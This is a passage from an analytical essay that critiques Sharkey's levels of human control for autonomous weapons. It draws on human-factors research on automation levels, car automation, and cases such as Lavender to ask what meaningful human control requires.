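The Böll report's requirement to deliberate before "any and every attack" would prevent this at control level 1, provided each vehicle counts as a separate attack. A similar phrase could be added to level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give a more general answer with if-then rules that use the level only in the "then" part. The "if" part covers danger, so the level does not have to measure it.

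That answer works, but it means a level alone gives very little information about a weapon. A government would also have to state, for example, that each approval covers one target within two kilometres and expires after ten minutes. For groups of weapons, a diagram might be clearer than a number. Team Design Patterns, which van Diggelen and Johnson helped develop in 2019, are simple diagrams of how people and machines divide roles and coordinate their work. They are a general design tool, but such a diagram could show that a single officer's approval releases 40 munitions.

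### More involvement with less control

The scale also seems to imply that a person has more control the more they take part in the attack. Suppose an officer approves sixty targets an hour without knowing how the software found them. A commander sends out a weapon that can attack only tanks, only on a strip of ground between two minefields, and only for twenty minutes. No tank has arrived yet, so the final target selection will be automatic. The officer is at control level 3 and the commander at level 5, but the commander can predict far better what the weapon will hit.

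Several authors defend this kind of advance control. Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that weapons without direct human input could be lawful in many situations if people still decide when and how to use them. Umbrello (2021) goes further in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*. Building on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, he argues that people can sometimes give up direct operation of a system and gain more control over it as a whole.

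Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists three practical ways to control a weapon: limiting the weapon itself (for instance, to certain types of target), limiting where people use it, and supervising it during use. Sharkey's levels cover only supervision and the choice of target. But Puscas also explains why the first two controls are not enough. An operator with a good interface can step in when something happens that the plan did not anticipate. For example, a tank crew on the strip between the minefields might climb out and surrender, and the commander's limits would not protect them.

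A person can also lose control while the level stays the same. The engineer Mica Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. A software update that halved a weapon's error rate could therefore leave the operator with the same veto but less ability to use it. The weapon might still be safer overall, but the level would not reflect either change.

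Car makers have had similar trouble with their own levels. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) criticises the American scale for automated cars. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. The paper compares the driver to one member of a two-person team whose other member has all the instructions and may stop work without warning, but the driver gets all the blame if the team fails. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla crash in 2018, Tesla said it could only have happened because he was not paying attention, but engineers had known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine well for long periods.

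Under the standard behind that scale, a car's level is based on what the manufacturer intended, not on measurement. An army that assigned control levels this way could record an overloaded crew as having a veto, then blame the crew for not using it. The chair of the UN expert group avoided this problem by defining an autonomous weapon according to what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. But knowing what a system can do is not enough to tell whether its crew can keep up with it.

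Sharkey can fairly say that he never treated approval without understanding as adequate control, since he rejected control level 3 in 2018 for that reason. His ranking is also easier to defend if everything else stays equal. If the officer and the commander both worked within the same strip, twenty minutes and list of permitted targets, adding a human approval could only reduce the number of wrong attacks. In practice, though, a commander who knows that an officer will approve each strike may feel able to allow attacks over a larger area, and the approval could then do more harm than good.

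### The engineers' quarrel

Engineers who work with levels of automation also disagree about what the levels are useful for. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, with replies from other specialists. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber listed several criticisms of the levels, including that some should never be used, that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they do not address the right design question.

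Sharkey would agree that some levels should never be used. The criticism about responsibility is more of a problem for him, because he hoped his classification would make it easier to see who is responsible for an attack. In Ekelhof's example, even if everyone agreed on the control level, it would still be unclear whether the pilot, the commander or the intelligence staff should be held responsible for a mistake.

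Kaber wanted to keep the levels but make them more detailed, so that they would describe how people respond to each one, including their performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong (Kaber, 2019, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*). Endsley, who runs the research firm SA Technologies and had published a set of levels with Kaber in 1999, replied in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. According to Kaber's summary, she considered the levels useful but too narrow. In her own model, the level is one variable among several, alongside the design of the interface and the way people interact with the automation.

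Kaber and Endsley disagree mostly about where to put the detail missing from the levels. Kaber would add it to the levels themselves, and Endsley would put it into a larger model around them. For weapons, Endsley's approach seems more practical, because a scale that described every combination of target, area, time, interface and training would need hundreds of levels, too many for diplomats to use.

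Jamieson and Skraaning thought neither kind of repair would be enough to fix the levels. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had ranked their cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. With experience, several of the airlines concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and many of the combinations can't be ranked above or below one another. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes. In 2012 the Defense Science Board had also judged that levels of autonomy were an unproductive scientific basis for planning the Pentagon's research.

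The airlines' experience is evidence against ranking whole weapons on one scale. One drone might find targets automatically but need a pilot to fly it, while another flies itself but needs an analyst to find the targets. Neither is clearly more automated. The airlines' experience is weaker evidence against Sharkey's scale, which covers only the choice of target. Sheridan and Verplank had also limited their table to a single step.

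By 2018 Sheridan himself doubted that there could be a science of dividing work between people and machines. He expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", and he gave the American levels of automation for cars as an example of levels that did not suit their context. If he is right, a government cannot use any scale to predict how much control an officer will have at control level 3. It would have to test the officer at a realistic pace, on the screen the officer would actually use.

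In her reply, Cummings saw no use for the levels in design except to classify systems. She would divide work by the kind of thinking it takes and by how uncertain the situation is. Matching a radar signal to a known type of launcher might mostly involve applying rules, which machines do well. Working out why a column of trucks has stopped beside a hospital takes knowledge and judgment, and a machine is more likely to encounter something it wasn't prepared for. This division could suit weapons better than a ranking, since it puts people where their judgment is most useful. But someone would still have to decide which kind of situation the weapon was in, and a weapon might treat an ambiguous case as routine.

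Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber's *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) is a chapter in the same book as Sharkey's *Staying in the loop*. It questions the scale's underlying assumption that human and machine can be separated and decisions moved from one to the other. Suchman and Weber trace ideas of autonomy through early cybernetics and modern robotics, and want the debate to consider more than the individual human and machine. They also see automation as the result of what people choose to fund and build, rather than as an inevitable advance, and so think people can choose differently.

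This criticism applies well to Lavender. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was neither independent of the software nor simply obeying it, because commanders had already accepted an error rate, and the officer's instructions and screen determined what counted as a check. But Suchman and Weber want to strengthen the case against autonomous weapons, and Sharkey thanks Suchman for comments on his 2018 working paper. The law also needs the distinction they complicate, since a court can try an officer or a commander but not a combination of officer, software and screen.

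### What a simple scale can expose

Sharkey's guide for campaigners accepts that a case may fall between two levels of the scale or need a new level. The F-16 on the rainy night may be one of those cases. The scale can still be useful if it helps people ask better questions.

A minister who promises that "a human is in the loop" could mean an officer who deliberates or one who merely clicks "approve". If asked for the control level, the minister has to explain who proposed the target and what would have happened if the officer had done nothing. Even a vague answer would be informative. We can find out whether a weapon would have fired without approval even if five levels are too crude to predict how well the officer will judge, as engineers may object.

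Kaber (2019) similarly recommends using the levels at the beginning of a project, to identify workable ways of dividing tasks between people and machines, and then turning to more detailed methods as the design develops. Diplomats who are starting to draft rules are arguably at that early stage too. The levels can show them where they disagree, as with Crootof's three imaginary states. To write the rules, they would also need to settle the number of targets, the area, the duration and what the operator must know.

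Relying on the control level alone is risky. If a treaty banned control level 5 and allowed level 3, a manufacturer could make a banned weapon legal by adding an "approve" button, even if nobody had time to read the screen beside it. According to Hawley, American air-defence units met their requirement for "positive human control" in a similar way. Inspectors could make this workaround harder by watching a crew handle a realistic number of targets, including some that should be rejected, before accepting the level an army claimed.
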